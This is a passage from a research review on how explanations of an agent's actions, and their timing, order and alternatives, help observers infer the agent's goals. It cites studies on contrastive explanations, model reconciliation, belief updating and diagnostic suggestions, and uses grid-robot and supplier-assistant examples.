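Fouilhé and colleagues later compared two ways of presenting the conflicts. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan an afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 minimal conflicts. One group picked from fixed question types and received answers from templates. The other group could ask questions in their own words or choose from suggestions, and a language model translated between the participants and the program that calculated the conflicts.

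Task success was nearly the same in both groups. The language-model group averaged 20.8 out of 27, and the template group averaged 20.5. People in the language-model group rated their explanations as more helpful for improving their plans. Everyone had access to explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either kind helped.

The researchers added suggested questions because people in an earlier pilot study had struggled to think of their own. Participants chose 62% of their questions from the suggestions, often asking whether they could add any other goals while keeping the current ones. That question covers many alternatives, and a person can ask it without having thought of any of them.

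Knowing which goals conflict can also help an observer infer someone's priorities. Suppose a family's plan includes the match but not dinner. If the observer knows that the two conflict, she can infer that the family put the match first. If she thinks there was time for both, she may conclude that the family didn't want to cook. Neither experiment tested such an inference, because the researchers told participants what each goal was worth and asked them to find a plan.

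### Why this and not that?

A *contrastive explanation* compares the agent's action with one particular alternative, called the *foil*. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a program can produce one. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions by reasoning about its beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, the agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own.

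The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" contains six reasons. The agent wants kitchen coffee, its own card is available, that card meets the kitchen's requirement for a staff card, and the colleague with the office coffee is out. The agent also prefers its own card to someone else's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, the only reasons left are that its own card was available and that it preferred that one.

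The method removes from the explanation whatever the action and the foil have in common. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated examples, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even when the full explanation was much longer. But the short answer about the card omits the wish for kitchen coffee, because both cards would have satisfied that wish. An observer who didn't already know the agent's goal would not learn it from this answer.

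A foil therefore reveals the goal only if it suits a different goal. If the user asks why the assistant copied Harlow's prices instead of attaching the contract, the answer may be that a table is easier to read. If she asks why it copied them instead of accepting Harlow's offer, the assistant can't answer truthfully without mentioning that it was comparing suppliers.

Winikoff gave people contrastive explanations, full explanations or none, in scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed answers from 104 people, after excluding inattentive and inconsistent responses. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the difference was similar for the drone. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that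 the system had acted correctly than people given none.

People didn't always prefer the contrastive version. In one scenario, that version explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have expected the robot to toss it. The study measured participants' opinions, including how well they felt they understood, but didn't ask them to identify a goal.

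An explanation can also justify an action without naming an alternative. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) collected subjective ratings from 100 people of seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route. People trusted an explanation more, and felt they understood it better, when it added that a move led to the shortest route. When the robot explained only its most important choices, people spent less time on the explanation but felt they understood less.

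### Testing alternatives in a simulation

None of the experiments on explanations described so far tested goal identification. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, but with a language model in place of human observers. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of self-driving cars by simulating alternatives.

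Suppose someone asks why a car moved into the left lane. A language model can use the simulator to remove another vehicle, add one, or change what a vehicle does. If the model removes the vehicle that had cut in ahead, the car stays in its lane. The model then puts that vehicle back and forces the car to stay in its lane, and the car has to slow down. After up to ten rounds, the model writes an explanation based on the results.

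In a 2025 preprint, Gyevnár and colleagues used ten driving scenarios and five language models. As a comparison, each model also wrote an explanation without using the simulator. A different model, Claude 3.5, then tried to identify the car's goal from four options. With no explanation, it was right 56% of the time.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Judge's accuracy without simulation | Judge's accuracy with simulation |
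|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that the simulations improved goal prediction by at least 23% for four of the five models. The smallest relative improvement was equivalent to about 14 percentage points. Without simulations, explanations from four of the five models made the judge slightly less accurate than no explanation did. Explanations based on simulated alternatives may therefore help where merely plausible ones do not.

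The evidence is weak. Each figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also reported AXIS's results for the round whose explanation the judge had rated highest, which gave AXIS an advantage. They recommend repeating the evaluation with people.

AXIS had trouble with scenarios in which another driver behaved irrationally. A simulator can test only the alternatives that a person or program proposes, and the language models never proposed one in which a vehicle broke the rules, apparently because they assumed that every driver was rational.

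### Which alternatives are worth showing

To compare goals by the cost rule, an observer needs at most two plans for each goal, the best plan overall and the best plan that includes the observed steps. On the open grid, after the robot has moved up three squares and right one, she needs only three plans for the two goals. One seven-move route to B is enough because it includes the observed steps and is also the best route overall. For A, she needs a seven-move route and a nine-move route that includes the observed steps. A full list of the shortest routes to the two goals would have 42 entries.

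Such a short list doesn't show how many other plans were equally good, and that number can also be evidence. Suppose the observer adds goal C at (0,5) and has seen the robot move up three times. The only shortest route to C begins with these moves, as do six of the 21 shortest routes to A and six of the 21 to B. If the robot picks at random among the shortest routes to its goal, the probability of C is $1/(1 + 6/21 + 6/21)$, or about 0.64. If the observer compared only the extra steps each goal would require, the probability would stay at a third. A useful sample should therefore indicate how many similar plans each example represents.

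An observer can consider the plans an agent did not take without listing them all. In a qualitative study, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain why a plan's quality changed when a constraint was added to the problem. Participants used abstractions, which leave out some of the details. For a robot with 21 routes to each goal, two groups of routes, "up first" and "sideways first", may be easier to use than the separate routes.

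A carelessly chosen small sample can mislead. The three analyses in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment worked as a summary because the researchers had all nine results and chose the lowest, middle and highest. Three picked at random would include both extremes only one time in 12. Similarly, a sample of plans used to infer an agent's goal should cover the different goals the agent might have, rather than several versions of the same plan.

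The sample should also concentrate on choices that distinguish those goals. Chen and colleagues select "critical" points, where a bad choice would have a much worse result than a good one. A junction with a dead end on one side can be critical in this sense, but an efficient robot will avoid the dead end whether it is going to A or B. The user of the Harlow assistant should see that it could have accepted Harlow's offer, checked old invoices for overcharging or asked rival firms for prices, since she would learn little from a list of other spreadsheet layouts. She would also need to know which of these actions the assistant was aware of and had permission to take.

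## Does it matter whether people are told before, during or after?

People understand a series of steps better if they learn its goal beforehand rather than afterwards. The classic evidence comes from Bransford and Johnson (1972), who played people a recorded passage about an everyday procedure. One sentence was "First, you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup." Later sentences were about going elsewhere due to "lack of facilities" and not doing too much at once. Nothing in the passage revealed that the procedure was washing clothes.

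In the experiment described in InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a page for psychology students, 52 people heard a passage. Of these, 18 learned its topic beforehand, 17 just afterwards and 17 not at all. They all rated how well they had understood the passage, then had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Two judges independently counted how many of the passage's 18 ideas each person had recalled. According to *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory*, an article on memory research, people given such a topic cue beforehand understood and recalled more than those given it afterwards or not at all.

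Bransford and Johnson also tried this with a picture of balloons holding a loudspeaker up to a high window so that a musician in the street can serenade the woman inside. The accompanying passage, reprinted in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, begins "If the balloons popped, the sound wouldn't be able to carry". It makes sense to someone who has seen the picture. According to Nail IB's study aid *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension*, people who saw the picture first recalled 8.0 ideas on average. People who saw it afterwards recalled 3.6, the same as people who never saw it, and those who received only part of the context recalled 4.0.

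A listener who knows that the topic is laundry can interpret each sentence as it arrives. The groups are whites and colours, the facilities are a washing machine, and doing too much means overloading it. Someone who learns the topic at the end has to interpret the sentences from memory, and vague sentences are hard to remember when nothing connects them. Everyone in the experiment presumably knew how to wash clothes, but only the people told in advance could use that knowledge while they listened.

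This advantage is probably smaller for a user reading an assistant's log. Bransford and Johnson made their passages obscure on purpose, but a log entry such as "opened last year's contract" is clear by itself, and the user can reread it once she knows the goal. They also gave participants the goal and measured how well they understood the steps, whereas an observer has the harder task of inferring the goal.

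A late explanation can still help in other ways. In *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers* (Mayer and Bromage, 1980), 108 students read a text about a new programming language and received a short framework for understanding it either before or after reading. Students who had the framework first recalled more concepts and drew more inferences, while those who had it afterwards recalled more technical detail. A user who only wants to check that an assistant copied the right prices may therefore lose little by learning the goal later, though reading a programming text is only loosely comparable to checking an assistant's work.

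### Correcting what the observer believes

An explanation can correct an observer's mistaken belief that makes the agent's plan look odd, without naming the goal. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) uses an approach called *model reconciliation*. The robot plans with its own model of what each action requires, does and costs. The observer's model differs, so she expects a different plan. The robot explains its plan by giving her facts from its model that are missing or wrong in hers.

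Let $\pi$ be the robot's plan and $M$ the observer's model. The robot's plan looks odd to her to the extent that it costs more than the plan she thinks is best:

$$\text{gap}(M) = c_M(\pi) - c_M(G)$$

Here $c_M(\pi)$ is the cost of the robot's plan in her model, and $c_M(G)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for the goal in that model. A set of corrections counts as an explanation if it reduces the gap between the two costs. The explanation is *complete* if it reduces the gap to 0, so that the robot's plan is as good as any other she knows of. A *minimal complete explanation* does this with the fewest corrections.

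In the earlier grid with a wall above row 3, the robot has to go up three squares and right one even when it is heading for A. It then goes up two and left three, for a total of nine moves. An observer who doesn't know about the wall thinks seven would be enough, so the gap is 2. Once the robot tells her about the wall, the gap is 0.

This gap is the extra cost used to infer goals, but calculated for a whole plan. In goal recognition the observer keeps her model fixed and compares goals, while in model reconciliation everyone keeps the goal fixed and the robot changes her model. If she knows neither the goal nor the wall, she can't tell from an odd step which of the two she has wrong.

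If she doesn't know the robot's goal, the timing of the explanation about the wall affects what she infers as the robot moves. The table gives the probability she assigns to B while the robot is heading to A, using the simple cost rule with equal priors and $b = 1$.

| Probability of B after | 3 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves | 7 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer knows about the wall from the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
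| Observer doesn't know about the wall | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An explanation just before the fourth move would help as much as one before the start, because nothing earlier depends on the wall. If the robot mentions the wall only after its sixth move, the observer can redo her calculation and return to 0.50, the value she would have had if she had known all along. The order in which she gets the information doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. For an observer who remembers everything and always recalculates, the only harm in a late explanation is that she believes the wrong thing until it comes and may act on it. Once the robot has reached A, she can see where it went, so the explanation only tells her why it took a detour.

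Real observers may lose more than that. In Bransford and Johnson's experiments, people who learned the context after the balloon passage recalled less than half as much of it as people who learned the context beforehand, even though both groups had the same information.

### Giving each correction when it is needed

A complete explanation at the start may be more than a person can take in. Zakershahrak and colleagues imagine a man called Mark, whose voice assistant helps him get ready for work. One morning there are no coffee beans, his car has broken down, and he has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, the meeting when he is about to make breakfast, and the car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than announcing everything when he wakes up.

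Their method, *online explanation generation*, works out when to give each fact by comparing plans. The program calculates the plan the observer expects and finds the first step where the robot's plan differs. It then looks for the smallest set of facts that would make her expect that step, and schedules them just before the step. It adds those facts to its record of what she knows and repeats the process until she needs no more explanation.

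A fact given later can make an earlier step look wrong again, and the observer may then question something she had already accepted. A search that rules this out completely takes a lot of computing, so Zakershahrak and colleagues used a quicker one that goes back and tries again whenever it finds such a conflict. The robot therefore has to prepare the whole explanation before it starts, although it delivers the parts along the way.

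They built three versions. The first makes sure that every step so far fits the plan the observer now expects. The second considers only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person won't look back. The third allows for an observer who has several equally good plans in mind. On the grid with the wall, an observer who knows that the robot is going to A may expect it to go left first or up first. Under the third version, the robot explains nothing while it moves up, since one of the shortest routes she knows of begins that way, and it mentions the wall before it moves right.

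If the robot explains only its next action, an observer could find every action reasonable as it comes and still have almost entirely the wrong plan in mind. On ten test problems, the researchers scored the difference between the robot's plan and the plan a simulated observer expected after the explanations, from 0 (no difference) to 1. With the next-action version, the difference was at least 0.84 on all five bartending problems.

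To test the method on people, Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 online workers, 30 for each kind of explanation. Each supervised a simulated Mars rover that collected soil and rock samples, took pictures and sent the results to a lander. The introduction to the mission left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while solving spatial puzzles, which were there to keep them busy. They should have questioned only the two random actions that the researchers had inserted.

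| Explanation | Valid responses | Facts explained | Accuracy | Actions questioned, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 19 | 5 | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| In parts, spread at random | 19 | 5 | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| Timed parts, all steps so far | 20 | 6 | 0.86 | 5.3 |
| Timed parts, next action only | 18 | 5 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| Timed parts, several plans allowed | 18 | 3 | 0.87 | 4.9 |

People who received the explanation in timed parts were significantly more accurate than the others and reported a lower workload. The benefit seems to come from hearing a fact shortly before the step that depends on it. People who received the parts at random points did worse than those who received an undivided explanation, so dividing the explanation can't account for the benefit. One of the timed versions contained more facts than the undivided explanation, so the benefit didn't come simply from having less to learn.

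The accuracy scores mostly reflect how rarely people questioned actions that were fine. A participant who questioned nothing would have been right about 28 of the 30 actions and scored 0.93, higher than the average for any group. Zakershahrak and colleagues took fewer questions as a sign of greater trust in the robot.

They also excluded 56 of the 150 people for failing to identify the two random actions. Noticing such faults is a supervisor's main job, so the published accuracy leaves out the people who were worst at it. They excluded between 10 and 12 people from each group, which suggests that no kind of explanation made this failure much more common.

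All the participants knew the rover's mission from the start, so this experiment measured how well they understood single actions. It doesn't show whether giving the explanation in timed parts would help someone work out what the rover was trying to achieve. It also had no group that received the explanation after the rover had finished.

### The order of the parts

*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) studies which fact should come first when a person can receive only one at a time. In its example, two friends are planning a day out, and Amy wants to go to an outlet store. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will soon stop, and only then that it is a holiday and the shops are closed. The first two facts make Amy's plan look better, and the third ruins it. If Monica had started with the holiday, Amy could have changed her plan at once and used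 the other facts to choose somewhere else.

The researchers first studied the orders that people choose when they do the explaining. Participants played members of a rescue team who had to guide someone out of a building damaged by an earthquake, telling them about one hazard at a time. From these explanations, a program learned to estimate the effort $\rho$ that each new fact demands of the listener. It then chose the order with the lowest total,

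$$\sum_i \rho(M_i, M_{i+1})$$

where $M_i$ and $M_{i+1}$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the $i$th fact. The program's order matched the participants' in 23 of 27 cases from scenarios it had not learned from. One of the main things it had learned was to avoid facts that suddenly change the listener's plan. This suggests that listeners revise their plan after each fact instead of waiting for the end of the explanation.

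The researchers then tested whether the learned order helps the listener. They recruited 163 people to play someone trapped in a damaged nuclear plant. Each player was told one by one which places were dangerous and had four minutes to find a safe way out. The researchers used 87 of the responses, excluding those from people who took too long or failed a check question.

| Order of the facts | Found the correct plan | Workload score |
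|---|---|---|
| Order learned from people | 26 of 27 (96%) | 42 |
| Random order | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52 |
| By distance from the starting point | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58 |

The learned order gave the best results, but the evidence that it helped people find the correct plan is weak. A difference as large as the one between 26 of 27 and 41 of 48 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The lower figure for ordering by distance comes from only 12 people. The groups were also very unequal in size, and removing slow participants could have hidden some of the difficulty a bad order caused. The workload difference, however, was statistically significant.

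These participants knew their goal and had to find a way to reach it, whereas observers see the steps and have to infer the goal. If observers also revise their view after every fact, the order of an explanation could affect their first guess about the goal, but the experiment didn't test this.

### On either side of a decision

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) studied 303 people who received explanations from an AI system before its output, after it, or both. The system was biased in some conditions and unbiased in others. Explanations given beforehand seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and those given afterwards when it was unbiased.

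This may be because an advance explanation tells people what to look out for, which is useful only if something is wrong. But the people who design or use a system often don't know in advance whether it is biased, so they can't choose the timing on that basis. This may be a reason to give both explanations. People who saw both tended to report better trust calibration, meaning they felt their trust was closer to what the system deserved, whether or not it was biased. However, they had more explanation than anyone else, and there were concerns that the content was repetitive.

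The researchers measured perceived trust calibration, understanding of the system, and satisfaction with it. People can be wrong about whether they trust a system the right amount, so measuring actual calibration would require comparing how much they relied on the system with how often it was right.

Advance warning can also make an agent easier to predict but less welcome. Stange and Kopp (2021), in *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, compared a social robot that explained an undesirable action before it acted with one that explained it afterwards. People found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it first, although Stange and Kopp had expected the advance explanation to improve people's opinions. In exploratory analyses, whose results need confirming, people who heard the explanation first also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have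 contact with it, though they felt less uncertain about what would happen next.

People who hear that a robot is about to do something unpleasant, and can't stop it, have good reason to feel they lack control. The result might be different if they could object, as users can when an assistant asks them to approve its plan. The result also shows that trust is a poor guide to when an explanation is most informative. The advance explanation did poorly on trust but left people feeling they knew better what the robot was about to do.

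*Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) registers an experiment in which participants predict whether a loan applicant repaid a loan and can use an AI system's prediction. They say how much they would pay to see an explanation of that prediction, either before or after they decide. An explanation that comes after the decision can't improve it, so someone who would pay just as much for it is either curious or hasn't thought this through. Some participants also get a tutorial on this kind of reasoning, which could help separate the two. The experiment's measure is what people would pay for an explanation, not how well they understand it.

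### When an agent does something unexpected

A robot that explains every action soon becomes tiresome, so it has to choose when to explain. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents’ explainability to support trust*, argue that trust is most at risk when people first meet an agent and when it does something unexpected. New users have no experience to help them predict its behaviour, and surprised users have to revise their predictions. People are less likely to question an agent's reliability while it behaves as they expect.

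Papagni and colleagues base this on earlier research, not their own experiment. In one study they mention, people could follow a robot out of a risky situation. Participants reported significantly less trust in the robot when it failed, and those who had seen it fail were less willing to follow it later. The study supports their claim that mistakes damage trust, but it doesn't show when the robot should have explained itself.

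Explaining an action only when it surprises the observer works well if she knows the goal and needs help with a particular step. It can fail badly if she has the wrong goal in mind, because the agent's steps may look normal given that goal. In the Harlow case, if the user expected a renewal, an assistant that explained only surprising actions might say nothing until it was about to send the letter giving notice.

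The robot on the grid with the wall poses the same problem. The fourth move, to the right, puzzles an observer who knows the robot is going to A. An observer who doesn't know the goal concludes that it is going to B and sees nothing odd until it turns back at the seventh move. To time its explanation well, the robot would need to estimate which goal the observer thinks it has, as well as what she knows about the grid.

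### A few seconds before a manoeuvre

In the automated-driving study mentioned earlier, some explanations came seven seconds before an action and others only one second before. Researchers in this field are often interested in trust, because a car that brakes or changes lanes without warning can alarm the people inside it. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, reports that explanations before an action improved trust and understanding in earlier research, but that the best moment is still unclear, especially when people have other things to attend to.

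Bairy and colleagues previously used a model of human attention to predict that people need about three seconds to respond to an explanation. They tested this in a game where 17 participants collected coins of a certain colour while ignoring distractions. A brief cue told participants which colour to collect, and they took 2.58 seconds on average to act on it, close to the prediction.

If car passengers are about as fast, a warning one second before a lane change comes too late for most of them to act on it, though it could still reassure them that the lane change is deliberate. A warning seven seconds ahead would leave more than four seconds to spare. But the cue in the game was as short as an instruction can be, and an explanation such as "moving left because the van ahead is stopping" takes longer to understand. The game gives a rough minimum for how early a warning must come for people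 to act on it. It didn't compare cues before and after an action, so it gives no evidence that early warnings are better in other respects.

### What the studies measured

The studies differ as much in what they measured as in their timing.

| Study | Timing compared | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bransford and Johnson | Context before, after or never | Listen to an obscure passage | Comprehension and recall | Before was best; after was no better than never for recall of the balloon passage |
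| Mayer and Bromage | Framework before or after | Read about a programming language | Recall and inferences | Before: more concepts and inferences; after: more technical detail |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, on timed parts | Undivided, timed parts or random parts | Supervise a rover with a known mission | Judgement of single actions, workload | Timed parts were best, random parts worst for accuracy |
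| Zakershahrak and colleagues, on order | Three orders of the same kind of facts | Find a way out of a damaged plant | Correct plan, workload | Learned order was best, with small groups |
| Chen, Liao and Sundar | Before, after or both | Use a biased or unbiased AI system | Perceived trust calibration, understanding, satisfaction | Before when biased, after when unbiased; both raised perceived calibration |
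| Stange and Kopp | Before or after | Judge a robot's undesirable action | Opinions of the robot and its behaviour | Before: less uncertainty, but also less trust |
| Bairy and colleagues | No comparison | Collect coins after a cue | Reaction time, workload | 2.58 seconds to act on a cue |

None of these studies asked people to identify an agent's goal. Bransford and Johnson's is the most relevant to goal inference, because it shows how knowing a goal changes the way people understand steps. The experiments on timed parts and their order concern how people follow a plan whose purpose they already know. Stange and Kopp found that people felt less uncertain about the next action, but did not check whether they predicted it correctly. The other results, on trust, satisfaction, workload and reaction time, could be the same whether or not people had the goal right.

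An experiment on goal inference would also have to separate understanding a goal from being told it. If an assistant announces that it is looking for a new supplier, the user can name the goal without looking at any of the steps. She may still need to work out whether the assistant's actions fit that goal. An advance explanation may make this harder, because people can use a false goal to organise steps just as they use a true one. Someone who was told that Bransford and Johnson's laundry passage was about filing papers would find sensible meanings for the groups and piles it mentions.

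In the robot example, a false announcement would delay the observer by about one diagnostic action. Suppose the robot announces that it is going to B, and she considers this 90% likely to be true, but it then heads for A. She is in the same position as the earlier observer who expected the robot to go where it usually went. After the first sideways move she still slightly favours B, and she changes her mind only after the second. If a plan had only one diagnostic action, near the end, she might not find out the real goal in time.

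## Should alternatives be shown early or late?

As with the explanation about the wall, an observer who forgets nothing and reasons by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whether she learns of an alternative before or after the agent acts. For example, when the robot below the crate leaves by the east exit, she gives goal B a final probability of 0.88 whether she learns before or after the move that the west exit was open.

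With $W$ for the open west exit and $O$ for the move east, the posterior is

$$P(G \mid O, W) \propto P(G)\,P(W \mid G)\,P(O \mid G, W)$$

and it doesn't depend on which of the two facts she learned first. The middle term drops out because the exit is as likely to be open for a robot going to A as for one going to B. The result would change if the timing were itself a clue. Suppose an assistant mentions other suppliers only once it has decided to leave Harlow. A user who knows this habit can infer the goal from the mention alone.

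Apart from such clues, early and late disclosure might have different effects for five main reasons: the observer's memory, her attention, *anchoring* (staying too close to a first judgement), giving too much weight to the latest information, and what she does in between.

### Time to intervene

The observer's actions in between matter even if her memory and reasoning are perfect, because she can act only on what she knows at the time. Suppose she wanted the robot to go to A, but it misunderstood and is heading for B, two squares right and then five up. If she knows about the west exit, she can stop the robot after its first move, and it reaches A in a total of nine moves instead of seven. If she thinks the exit is shut, the probability she gives B reaches 0.88 only after the second move, and the total rises to 11.

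After that, further delay adds no moves, because the robot needs 11 in all whether she turns it back after the second move or lets it go to B first. Early information is therefore worth more than late information only if it arrives before a deadline. In the Harlow case, the deadline is the moment the assistant sends the letter giving notice. If the user changes the plan before then, only some work is wasted.

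### Knowing what to look for

An observer who already knows the alternatives can also recognise a diagnostic action when it happens. If the user knows that the assistant could accept Harlow's offer with a one-line reply, she will notice when it keeps working without replying. If she learns of the offer a day later, she has to think back to a step that seemed unremarkable at the time.

A doctor infers an illness from symptoms much as an observer infers a goal from actions. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) to diagnose nine simulated patients each. In every case, an illness more common than the patient's actual one could explain some of the symptoms. For example, a child with asthma might seem to have bronchitis.

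All the GPs read background information and the reason for the visit, and could then ask for more information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A second group first gave a diagnosis and then saw which other diagnoses their questions had not ruled out. A third group saw no list. The early group was right 69% of the time, the late group 65% and the group without a list 63%. The early group was significantly more accurate than the group without a list, but the late group was not. The researchers didn't directly compare the early and late groups, and the uncertainty ranges for the two overlap.

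The early list contained 17 diagnoses on average, most of which were irrelevant to the patient, while the late list was tailored to each GP's questions. The early group didn't suffer from seeing the longer list, which suggests that irrelevant possibilities weren't a serious distraction. The researchers also found no difference in how much information the groups asked for. The early list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and GPs could bring it back by pressing a button, so they didn't have to memorise it.

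Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues built early suggestions into GPs' record software for a follow-up study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017). In the study, 34 GPs saw patients played by actors, with and without the suggestions on different days. The suggestions again improved accuracy and didn't significantly lengthen the consultations, according to *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022).

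A GP chooses what to ask next, though, and may use the list to ask better questions. A user reading an assistant's log has less control over the evidence. She can open a file or check a message, but she can't make the assistant take a more revealing step.

Another medical trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), gave 70 doctors an AI system and up to six cases based on real patients. 27 doctors saw the system's ranked diagnoses first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers, then saw the system's diagnoses with comments on where the two agreed and disagreed. The doctors who saw the system's diagnoses first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the system's diagnoses. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance.

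The doctors who saw the AI's view first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. But the system alone scored 87% overall, so doctors could have done well by adopting its answers. The trial doesn't show what an early list does when its first suggestion is wrong. Late suggestions can also change people's minds for the better. After seeing them, doctors improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

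Everett and colleagues also noticed a weakness in asking the person first. They had told the system to analyse each case independently, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answers influenced it. An assistant that has already been given the user's guess about its goal might offer only alternatives close to that guess.

### The pull of a first guess

If people anchor on their first guess, an alternative that comes late will have too little influence. Psychologists have also found the opposite problem, in which people give too much weight to whatever they learned last. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a *belief-adjustment model* that tries to predict when order matters. If $S$ is a person's current belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the strength of a new piece of evidence from -1 to 1, then in its simplest form the new belief is

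$$S' = \begin{cases} S + s\,(1 - S) & \text{if } s > 0 \\ S + s\,S & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* explains that the model includes a contrast effect, in which stronger beliefs fall more after negative information and rise less after positive information.

Suppose the user's belief in renewal starts at 0.5. The assistant's opening of last year's contract is evidence for renewal with strength 0.6, and its failure to accept Harlow's offer is evidence against with the same strength. If she learns about the contract first, her belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If she learns about the offer first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. Bayes' rule would return her to 0.5 in either order if the two pieces of evidence were equally strong. In the model, order makes no difference when both pieces favour renewal. Strengths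 of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

The model therefore predicts that people who revise their belief after each item will give a conflicting alternative more weight if they see it last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this *recency effect* when pieces of evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the pieces differed more in value, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

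More recent evidence suggests that many people are less sensitive to order. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025), participants judged which of two states was true from four signals, each right 60% or 80% of the time. In some sequences, three signals favored one state and one favored the other, and the position of the odd signal varied. When signals are 80% reliable, belief in the state favored by three signals should end at 0.94 wherever the odd one comes.

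Only a quarter to a third of participants gave answers that depended on the order. When the odd signal came last, these participants' belief in the better-supported state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when that signal came earlier, and they often favoured the wrong state.

The other participants had a different bias. They reacted less to a conflicting signal when they had built up a belief from several signals than when Sarnoff gave them the same probability as a number. A late alternative may therefore have too little effect on most people who have formed a guess step by step, and too much on a minority. Sarnoff's signals were simpler than an assistant's actions, which people have to interpret as well as combine.

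### When a program has already named the goal

A program's prediction can act as an anchor too. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the mission of three planetary rovers. Participants saw six possible missions and about ten of the rovers' actions, and rated each mission's likelihood from 1 to 7. They then saw the missions that a goal recogniser predicted were most likely, and rated all six again. After receiving an explanation, they gave another rating.

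One kind of explanation listed only the observations that had most influenced the program. The other, a critique, also listed any reasons to doubt the prediction. In one example, the program favoured missions 2 and 6, but a rover that could collect only soil had just driven towards places where neither mission needed a soil sample. The critique included this fact, along with the fact that every action so far fitted missions 1 and 4. It therefore showed alternatives late, in this case other goals the rovers might have.

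The researchers analysed 141 surveys. In each scenario, two missions fitted the evidence equally well, and both counted as correct. The table shows the average rating that people who received only critiques gave these missions.

| The program's two predictions | Rating after the prediction alone | Rating after the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| One right, one wrong | 4.60 | 4.98 |
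| Both wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 |

The critique raised people's ratings of the correct missions when the program was at least partly right, but made no difference when the program was wrong, which is when people most needed the critique. It did not significantly lower their ratings of incorrect missions in any of the three cases. Other participants, who saw both kinds of explanation side by side, preferred the critique on five of six measures, including how well it helped them judge when to trust the program. Their preference is therefore not evidence that the critique helped them find the goal.

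This result fits anchoring, but it doesn't show that the critique came too late, because the critique always followed the prediction. To test that, some participants would have to see the same critique before the prediction. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that their critiques may not have been critical enough, or that the online workers may not have been engaged enough to use them.

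Alternatives can even strengthen a first guess. Kourtidis and colleagues ran three experiments to find out why early lists help doctors, and found no clear mechanism. In the second, doctors saw a list that included their diagnosis, and 9% changed it. In the third, doctors wrote down their first diagnosis and then saw a list that left out the most likely one, which was also their own. About 19% later changed their diagnosis. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may have reassured the doctors in the second experiment. Similarly, a user who has guessed that the assistant is renewing the contract might take the word "renew" on a list of possible goals as confirmation.

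In all three experiments, doctors who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it. Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that asking the doctors to state their certainty may have made them more reluctant to change their diagnosis. If so, asking a user what she thinks an assistant is doing before showing her the alternatives could make her less willing to change her first guess.

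### First impressions of the system

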